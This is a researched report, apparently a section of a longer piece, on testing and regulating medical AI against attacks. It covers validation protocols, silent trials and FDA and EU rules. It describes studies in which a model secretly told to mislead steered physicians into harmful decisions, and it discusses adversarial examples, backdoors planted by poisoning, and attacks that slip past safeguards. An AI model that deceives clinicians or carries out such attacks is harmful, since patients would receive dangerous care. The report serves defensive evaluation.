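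Ordinary software can catch some bad advice by using a drug database to check each proposed drug against the patient's other drugs, allergies and conditions. It blocks known dangers whatever justification the model generates. Of the 12 scenarios in the study by Lee and colleagues, this would probably catch three: thalidomide in pregnancy, methotrexate in pregnancy, and the opioid meperidine with a type of antidepressant that can make it fatal. The other nine involve oxycodone or red ginseng, which a database might allow for many of those patients.

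A database check also depends on the patient's record. It won't block thalidomide if the record doesn't show that the patient is pregnant, so the assistant should not be able to edit the fields that the check uses. It also won't catch a vaccine that the model failed to recommend or an MRI scan that the patient didn't need. The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues covers more kinds of advice but raises many false alarms.

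### Physicians as the last check

Hospitals often rely on a physician to approve what an AI assistant proposes. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* is the study behind the October 2026 reports that AI could steer experienced physicians into errors. When the model was secretly instructed to mislead them, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when it was instructed to help. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model.

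The comparison is with a helpful model, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done alone. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) also notes that the cases were simulated and the steering was deliberate. Even so, the physicians accepted about half of the harmful suggestions while working in their own field.

General training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

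Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps doctors resist misleading AI output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care doctors resisted an AI's mistakes better than medical students did, but the study of 225 physicians found no clear protection from experience. One possible explanation is that the 225 participants were all qualified physicians, so they differed less in experience than doctors and students do. Another is that a model instructed to mislead can adapt its arguments to a doctor's objections, which makes it harder to resist than a fixed mistake.

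How often physicians catch harmful advice also depends on which attacks the software defences miss. Suppose an attack changes the model's advice in 26.8% of cases and physicians accept 49% of the harmful advice. They would then accept harmful advice in about 13% of attacked cases. If software reduced the first figure to 3.7% and physicians still accepted 49%, the result would be about 1.8%. But the attacks that get past the software will probably be those that most resemble ordinary clinical opinion, and physicians are likely to accept more than half of those.

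Human review should therefore give the physician information that the model hasn't selected or rewritten. The screen could show the original referral letter beside the model's summary, mark the document each recommendation came from, and display the drug database's result separately. A physician could also record a provisional plan before seeing the model's. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of prompts meant to reduce over-reliance on AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026).

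Staff approval is likely to work better for concrete actions than for medical arguments. A nurse can refuse to let an assistant email a patient's file to an unknown address without judging whether its reasons are sound. But if staff have to approve hundreds of routine steps a day, they will probably stop reading them, so a hospital should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

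## Validating robustness before patients are affected

After a hospital has hardened a model, filtered its inputs and limited its access, it still has to test whether the whole system is safe to use. It should set the passing scores before it runs any tests, because staff can usually find a reason to excuse a disappointing result once the hospital has paid for a tool.

### From patient harm to pass marks

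A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day might use a triage tool to look for collapsed lungs and move suspected cases to the front of the reading queue, with a radiologist still reading every X-ray the same day. The hospital should write this down as the tool's intended use. If the hospital later let the tool clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, a missed case would go undiagnosed instead of waiting a few hours, and the tool would need much stricter validation.

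The threat model depends on the intended use. An intruder who hid a collapsed lung from this tool would cause only a delay. A more plausible attacker might be an outside clinic that sends X-rays to the hospital and wants its own patients' scans read first. The clinic controls its images and can tell whether a trick worked by how quickly the report comes back. Accidental changes, such as a new X-ray machine or a different file format, are much more likely than either attack.

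Suppose four of the 200 patients have a collapsed lung, and clinicians decide that the tool must not add more than 45 minutes to anyone's wait. Any X-ray the tool flags may be read before that of a patient whose collapsed lung it missed. If each reading takes three minutes, 15 flagged X-rays add at most 45 minutes to that patient's wait. A tool that detects 90% of collapsed lungs flags 3.6 true cases on an average day, so it can raise at most 11.4 false alarms among the other 196 patients. Its specificity must therefore be at least 94.2%. Clinicians could not work out the effect on waiting times from a pass mark such as "AUROC above 0.95".

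Some tools cause several kinds of harm that are hard to compare. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes a cost matrix, which gives each kind of mistake its own penalty. Developers then train the model to minimize the total penalty.

The table sets out a protocol for the triage tool. All its thresholds are illustrative.

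| Step | Illustrative pass mark | What a pass can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use, threats and pass marks | Clinicians and security staff sign them before testing | Which results will matter | Whether the list of threats is complete |
| 2. Expert-labelled test set | Finds 282 of 300 collapsed lungs; false alarms on at most 5% of other X-rays | Accuracy on this hospital's past patients | Accuracy elsewhere or later |
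| 3. Outside hospitals | The same marks at each of three hospitals | Whether the tool depends on one hospital's machines or habits | Results on a machine that none of them has |
| 4. Corruption tests | Sensitivity falls by at most 3 points on images radiologists can still read | Resistance to the listed faults | Resistance to other faults or to attacks |
| 5. Adaptive attack | No attacked X-ray waits more than four hours | Whether the safeguards hold against this team | Whether a better attack exists |
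| 6. Subgroups | At least 85% sensitivity in every group with 50 or more cases | Large gaps between groups | Gaps in smaller groups |
| 7. Silent trial, 12 weeks | The marks from step 2, with 99% of results inside five minutes | Distribution shift and workflow faults | Attacks, or how staff react to the output |
| 8. Staged release | No longer waits for other urgent patients | How staff use the tool | Rare harms |

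### Building the test set

Several radiologists should label each test X-ray without seeing the tool's output. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which consensus among radiologists rose from 41.8% after the first independent readings to 96.8% after adjudication, a procedure for resolving disagreements. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since a panel may defer to its most senior member. If a patient later had a CT scan, the panel should check the label against that scan. But doctors order CT scans mainly for doubtful or serious cases, so a test set of only these patients would be unrepresentative.

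The tool has to score above 90% in the test to show that its true sensitivity is at least 90%. If it finds 282 of 300 collapsed lungs, or 94%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 96%. This hospital would take 75 days to see 300 cases. If the developers adjust the model after studying its mistakes, they need new cases for the next test, because the adjusted model may have learned to handle only the old ones.

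Few published models are tested on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found such tests in 40 of 213 studies, and most of those used another public collection rather than patients from other hospitals. For Parkinson's disease, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found them in 20 of 264. The triage tool's buyer should choose test hospitals that differ from its own in ways that might matter later, such as the make of the X-ray machine, because three similar teaching hospitals would add cases but little information.

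### What 300 successes prove

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is about 4.9%. So if a hospital sees no failures in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

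The rule is most useful as a warning about small groups. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. In one trial, the model detected every obstructed kidney in girls, and the paper gives the confidence interval as 100% to 100%, but there were only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls. A model with a true sensitivity of 61% would detect all six about 5% of the time. (The 61% comes from the exact formula, which is better than 3/n with so few cases.) The observations weren't all independent either, since the trial's 75 observations of obstructed kidneys came from 28 patients.

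The rule also requires cases drawn at random, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose one in 10,000 of the permitted changes to an X-ray would make the tool miss a collapsed lung. A tester who tried 300 random changes would have a 97% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker who followed the gradient might find one almost every time. If a team runs one particular attack on 300 randomly chosen X-rays and it never works, the rule gives an upper limit on how often that attack, with those settings, would work on other X-rays, but not on how often a better attack would work.

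### Stress tests and attacks

The corruption tests should include faults that the hospital's own equipment produces, as well as failures outside the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends testing missing inputs and failures of other services the model depends on. For example, if the triage tool's server stops responding, X-rays should return to the ordinary queue instead of waiting for a score.

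An outside team should then attack the complete system with full knowledge of its defences. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all 13 defences they studied, so the hospital can't realistically require that no attack change the model's output, but it can require that a successful attack do little harm. Ordinary software could move any X-ray that has waited three hours to the front of the queue, whatever score the tool gave it. This would also limit the delay from accidental misses. The software could alert staff when one sender's share of flagged X-rays rises sharply, to guard against the queue-jumping clinic.

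### How often developers report such tests

Public documents rarely show whether a manufacturer has already run these tests. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened the public summaries of 1,105 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2021 and 2025. They found evidence of robustness in 299, or 27% of all the summaries. They report the share as 57.6% because they first excluded 586 summaries that lacked relevant evidence.

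Most of that evidence concerned whether a device gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. Salih and colleagues don't count adversarial tests separately, so the share of devices with one is unknown, though probably far below 27%. A manufacturer may also have run tests that appear only in its confidential submission.

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that 54.2% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 mentioned cybersecurity, though a mention may cover only passwords or encryption. Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, so a buyer usually has to do its own subgroup tests.

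Research papers do slightly better, at least those already about robustness. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 such studies. Adversarial attacks came up in 22% of the applications using images and 7% of those using physiological signals, such as heart traces. Only one study attacked a model that processes clinical notes. These shares are almost certainly lower among clinical models as a whole. In the brain tumour review, none of the 213 studies gave usable figures for performance under noise, reduced resolution or a change of scanner.

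Buyers also need to check what "adversarial" means in a report. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for safety tests with adversarial inputs, but its examples are severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, which are not designed to fool a model.

### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can program these attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write the code, run four tests and report a score out of 100.

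The first test, worth 35 points, measures how far a one-step gradient attack lowers the model's AUROC. The second, worth 25, measures how well an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. The other two are worth 20 points each. One checks the model's calibration. The other moves a patient's data in small steps towards those of a patient with the opposite outcome and counts the steps until the prediction changes.

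Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each produced acceptable results in all 18 runs, and the older GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o submitted nothing. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it got the four results right but added them up wrongly. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The agents' instructions included an outline of the code for each attack, so they didn't have to work out how a particular system might fail, which is the hard part of an adaptive attack. The clinical models were also small, using at most 30 measurements per patient, and none was a neural network. An agent's result for each test counted as correct if it was within 0.10 of the reference value, so for one model whose true robustness score was 0.004, an answer of 0.104 would have passed.

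The score is a bigger problem. Eniolade devised it, and nobody else has yet validated it. Under the paper's formula, which subtracts the fall in AUROC from 1, a model whose AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 under attack gets half the points on the first test, although the paper says it gets close to zero. With full marks on the other three tests, it would score 82.5 in total, above the 80 needed for the verdict "production". A hospital could therefore approve a model that a simple attack had reduced to guessing.

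Two of the models had perfect scores on the first test, but Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may have been too weak. It took its gradients from a simpler substitute model, which may not have resembled the target closely enough. Agents like these could save a hospital a lot of programming, especially for repeating known tests, but a person still needs to judge whether the attacks were strong enough.

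In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that took medical exam questions a language model had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds, basing each change on the model's previous answers. The changes included distracting stories and physiologically impossible details. The models eventually answered 94% of these questions incorrectly, and the most robust model, o4-mini, answered 69% incorrectly.

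These percentages count questions on which at least one attempt succeeded, so they are not everyday error rates. The audit is more useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models than for predicting how many patients would get bad advice.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Kwong and colleagues ran one at a children's hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020. Their kidney model had an AUROC of 0.90 on past images. In the trial, the AUROC fell to 0.50, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, which means the model flagged every kidney.

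The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised its AUROC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised its AUROC to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of images, and in a second silent trial its AUROC reached 0.91, but its specificity was still only 54%.

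A laboratory test would probably have missed this fault, because researchers usually prepare test images the same way as training images. The trial kept the faulty version from influencing anyone's treatment.

Smaller losses seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models for laboratory prediction tasks, in which the models' AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One possible reason is that some data that appeared available in the archive weren't available at the moment of prediction. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy on results from the silent trial.

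A silent trial can also show that the patient population has changed. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent trial that collected 375 chest X-ray exams in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within four days after 10.1% of these exams, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. For a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that change alone would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from about 70% to 50%.

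In Britain's National Health Service, a silent trial of a tool that prioritises chest X-rays helped staff choose its settings and prepare its safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. None of these accounts describes a hospital abandoning its model. Some hospitals probably have, but teams that drop a model have less reason to publish.

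In 12 weeks, the triage tool would process 16,800 X-rays, about 336 of them showing a collapsed lung. The hospital could compare the tool's output with the radiologists' ordinary reports and ask a panel to reread every X-ray on which the two disagree. The panel should also reread a random sample of the others, to estimate how many cases both the tool and the radiologist missed. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that silent trials also record delays, missing inputs and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for.

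The trial would be very unlikely to reveal anything about attacks. If someone had altered one X-ray in every 100,000, the trial would have about a 15% chance of including an altered X-ray, and staff might not notice it.

### Release, monitoring and a way back

Evidence from after release is scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) takes the figures in its title from a census of FDA-cleared devices up to December 2025. Only 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial (HealthDay, 2026).

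The hospital should therefore treat the release as another test. It could first show the tool's output to a few radiologists, then switch the tool on for everyone on randomly chosen days and compare waiting times with those on the other days. This would show whether staff ignore the tool or trust it too much, which a silent trial can't show.

Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish three changes that can make a model less accurate over time. The inputs may change, for instance because patients are older, and staff can detect this by tracking image brightness, file formats and patients' ages. The disease may become more or less common, and the number of alarms gives some warning of this. The relationship between the image and the diagnosis may also change, perhaps because radiologists adopt a new definition, and staff can detect this only by comparing the model's output with correct diagnoses.

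With the illustrative figures, the triage tool flags about 13 X-rays on a normal day, and random variation should rarely take it above 24. A fault like the one in Toronto would push the number to 200 on the first day. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the daily count would drop by only 0.4, too little to notice. To detect that loss of sensitivity, the hospital has to count missed cases. In 30 days the tool would miss about 24 of 120 collapsed lungs instead of 12. An alarm set at 19 misses would catch the change about 90% of the time and go off falsely in about 3% of normal months.

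Once radiologists can see the tool's output, their reports are a less independent check on it, so a colleague should reread a random sample of images without seeing that output. An attack on one patient won't show up in averages, so the hospital should log each image's digital fingerprint, its score and the model version to let staff investigate a suspicious case later.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs after development, few of which monitored a model in live use. They conclude that monitoring is easier to act on when linked to a corrective step. For the triage tool, the hospital should name someone on every shift who can switch it off without waiting for a committee.

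Restoring the previous version of the model helps if an update caused the problem. If a new X-ray machine caused it, the old version may fail too, and the safe choice is returning to the ordinary queue. Staff should practise working without the tool before they have to.

The hospital should retest after any change to the model, its alarm threshold, the X-ray machines or the software that handles the images. It should run the old and new versions on the same cases, because versions with equal scores can make different mistakes. If each version finds 282 of 300 collapsed lungs, the new one may still miss ten that the old one found. Radiologists should look at those ten before the update goes live, in case they have something in common.

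The attack tests also need attacks computed against the new version, because images made to attack the old version may fail on the new one even if it is no more robust.

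## What regulators ask manufacturers to show

American and European regulators now expect manufacturers of medical AI to consider attacks on their models, but mostly let each manufacturer decide which attacks to test and what counts as a pass. Some of the documents below are laws, which manufacturers must obey. Guidance explains how a regulator thinks manufacturers can comply with the law, but they may choose another way. A standard is a technical document, usually from a professional body, that manufacturers can cite as evidence of good practice.

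### Section 524B and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American law on medical devices. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone who applies to sell one must give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and release fixes on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws.

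The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued on 3 February, counts a device with even a USB port as able to connect to the internet, so a triage tool on a hospital server would almost certainly be a cyber device.

Section 524B doesn't mention AI, and its requirement to fix flaws suits ordinary software better than a trained model. A manufacturer can replace a faulty PDF component. But nearly every undefended image model is vulnerable to PGD attacks, and no update removes that weakness completely. It is unclear whether this weakness counts as a "known unacceptable vulnerability", which the manufacturer would have to fix.

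The FDA recommends several kinds of security test. In fuzz testing, software feeds the device large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, testers try to break into the device, and their report should include how independent they were, how long they spent, what methods they used and what they found.

A device could pass these tests and still be easy to fool. The guidance lists "robustness" under malformed and unexpected inputs, so the word probably means that the software keeps working when it receives a damaged file. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so the triage tool would process it normally but give the wrong answer.

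The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can refuse a device over its security. The guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's extra test data were inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the software was not equivalent to the older product its application relied on.

Manufacturers can submit much less security evidence for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity. The FDA's examples include an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. If reviewers treat retrained models this way, they will miss risks, because retraining on poisoned data can plant a backdoor without changing the software.

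### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), addresses AI directly. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats the guidance covers, and the table explains them.

| Threat | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add false or altered data |
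| Model inversion and theft | Work out private details from a model, or copy it |
| Model evasion | Craft inputs that deceive the model |
| Data leakage | Obtain confidential data |
| Overfitting | Exploit a model that has memorised its training cases |
| Bias | Manipulate the training data to skew the model's results |
| Performance drift | Change the underlying data so that the model gets worse |

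Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen by accident, but they appear among the security threats because an attacker could also cause or exploit them. A manufacturer that notices drift should therefore not assume it was accidental.

According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, manufacturers should submit threat models that cover AI, the results of fuzz and penetration tests, and a description of their controls against data leakage. The law firm also lists adversarial training among the protections the FDA recommends. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate for ordinary patients, so manufacturers should be careful about using it.

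The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. It had been a second-tier priority the year before. No final version appears to have come out by early December. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two large trade associations found the draft at least partly redundant.

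### A recognised report and more questions

AAMI, an American association for medical technology, published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515) in 2025. The document covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion and compromised software libraries.

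The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards on 19 February 2026. Recognition lets manufacturers cite a document in their applications but doesn't oblige them to follow it. Arnett (2026) quotes Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, who has seen the FDA copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters telling manufacturers what their applications lack. Henry also criticises CR515 for not explaining how it fits into manufacturers' existing processes for developing medical software. CR515 is a "consensus report", a format that AAMI can publish faster than a full standard, with less review.

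The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI, including questions about data poisoning and access to personal data. Some concern products whose only connection is a USB port, or products for which the agency had never before asked for security documents. The firm gives no count, and it sees only its own clients' applications. The increase is still plausible given the regulators' new documents, and a reviewer's questions probably affect manufacturers more than the wording of a draft.

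### Updating a model after the FDA has cleared it

A manufacturer normally needs a new application for a significant change to a device. But it can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The current version dates from August 2025.

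The manufacturer still has to retest the model after each change, but only as the plan specifies. Suppose the maker of a triage tool plans to retrain it every six months and promises a sensitivity of at least 90% on new X-rays. If the plan includes no attack test, the maker could release ten new versions without testing any of them against attacks. An attack test in the plan would cover every version, provided the plan also required testers to compute new attacks for each one.

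### Europe's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Manufacturers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by providing a backup. If the system keeps learning after release, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs become its training data.

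The security duties are more explicit about AI than section 524B is. They include measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. This covers most diagnostic software. The outside body would check the Act's requirements as part of its ordinary assessment, so the manufacturer wouldn't need a separate approval.

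However, Article 15 doesn't apply to these devices yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

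One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards could matter more than Article 15 itself, because they may specify how to test for an "appropriate" level of robustness. Until 2028, manufacturers have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires software to reflect the state of the art in information security but doesn't specifically mention attacks on a model.

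### The international draft

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from several countries. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* is an April 2026 draft that national regulators may adopt in part, but it is not itself regulation or guidance. It warns that manufacturers may mistake the effects of poisoned data for natural drift. It also recommends tracking where data came from and controlling suppliers and labellers.

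The IMDRF suggests testing robustness through red teaming, in which a team deliberately looks for weaknesses, and through stress tests against noise, outliers and adversarial attacks. Grouping noise with attacks is risky because a manufacturer might test only against noise and report the model as robust, even though such tests reveal little about attacks.

### Is there a required score or attack?

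None of these documents appears to set a numerical threshold for robustness or to require a particular attack, such as PGD with a stated budget. The manufacturer has to choose the tests and justify them.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Robustness threshold | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Law in force | None | None specified |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | None | Recommends fuzz and penetration tests |
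| FDA draft on AI | Draft, not binding | None reported | Fuzz and penetration tests, according to Hogan Lovells |
| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | None reported | None reported |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to devices | None | None specified; requires protective measures where appropriate |
| IMDRF framework | Draft, not binding | Left to the manufacturer | Suggests stress tests and red teaming |

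A manufacturer that skips attack tests takes a risk. An FDA reviewer can ask for more evidence about a particular device, and a manufacturer that has none may face a delay or a refusal.

### Should regulators require fixed tests?

Fixed tests would make products comparable. A hospital choosing between two triage tools can't learn much from their robustness results if one maker tested with a one-step attack and the other used PGD with restarts. Manufacturers also have an incentive to choose weak attacks, and some would do so by accident. Even published studies have used PGD so badly tuned that it hardly affected the model. A small company might also prefer a clear requirement to spending months guessing what a reviewer wants.

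But the value of a fixed threshold depends on the attack used in the test. Suppose a regulator required an AUROC of at least 0.90 under PGD with a budget of 0.0015. The adversarially trained ResNet for kidney cancer would pass with 0.932, although an ordinary image file couldn't store a change that small, and PGD with a much larger budget usually fooled the network. Manufacturers would also design their models to pass the official test, and attackers would use a different method.

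Limits on pixel changes don't apply to health records or text either. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. The agency suggests assessing these devices somewhat like trainee doctors, first with benchmark tests of knowledge and safety, then with evidence from real or realistic clinical use.

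The paper also proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that general approach. Under it, a tool that only reorders a radiologist's queue would need less evidence than one that clears X-rays without a radiologist. The approach seems sensible for attacks too, since hardening the first tool against them could lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

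The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring would probably miss an attack on a few patients. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so there is no consensus yet on the wider approach.

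Regulators could standardise how manufacturers report attack tests without setting a fixed pass mark. Every manufacturer would publish its results and the full test settings, and reviewers would decide whether the results were good enough for the device's intended use. Hospitals would get comparable figures, and manufacturers of low-risk tools would not be forced to give up accuracy for robustness.

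### Tools outside device review

The most plausible attacks often target software that device regulators don't review. American law excludes administrative software, such as billing and claims systems, from the definition of a medical device, and an AI scribe that only writes up consultations is usually outside the definition too. So the FDA wouldn't normally review an insurer's claims model or a scribe like the one HiddenLayer took over.

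Some decision-support software is also exempt, if it advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice themselves. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that the FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, and that one marketing claim can change a product's legal status even if the technology doesn't change.

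General chatbots usually fall outside device review because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment, although many patients and doctors use them that way. The FDA's discussion paper raises the question of whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a tool's advice any less directive. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing for large-scale risks to society. A developer could meet that requirement without testing whether a planted message makes its chatbot recommend thalidomide in pregnancy.

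Hospital-built tools are another gap. Section 524B applies to whoever submits an application to the FDA, so a hospital that builds a model for its own patients and submits nothing has no duties under it. The FDA's cybersecurity recommendations also cover devices that need no application, but Henry told Arnett that the agency doesn't typically inspect hospitals. European law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without an outside assessment if the devices meet basic safety requirements and no equivalent product on the market would serve their patients as well. Because such a tool needs no outside assessment, it would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act.

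For all these tools, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks for attacks. Henry suggests questions for vendors that a hospital could also ask its own developers: which threats they modelled, what they assumed about the input data, what the system logs, how they test updates, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update.
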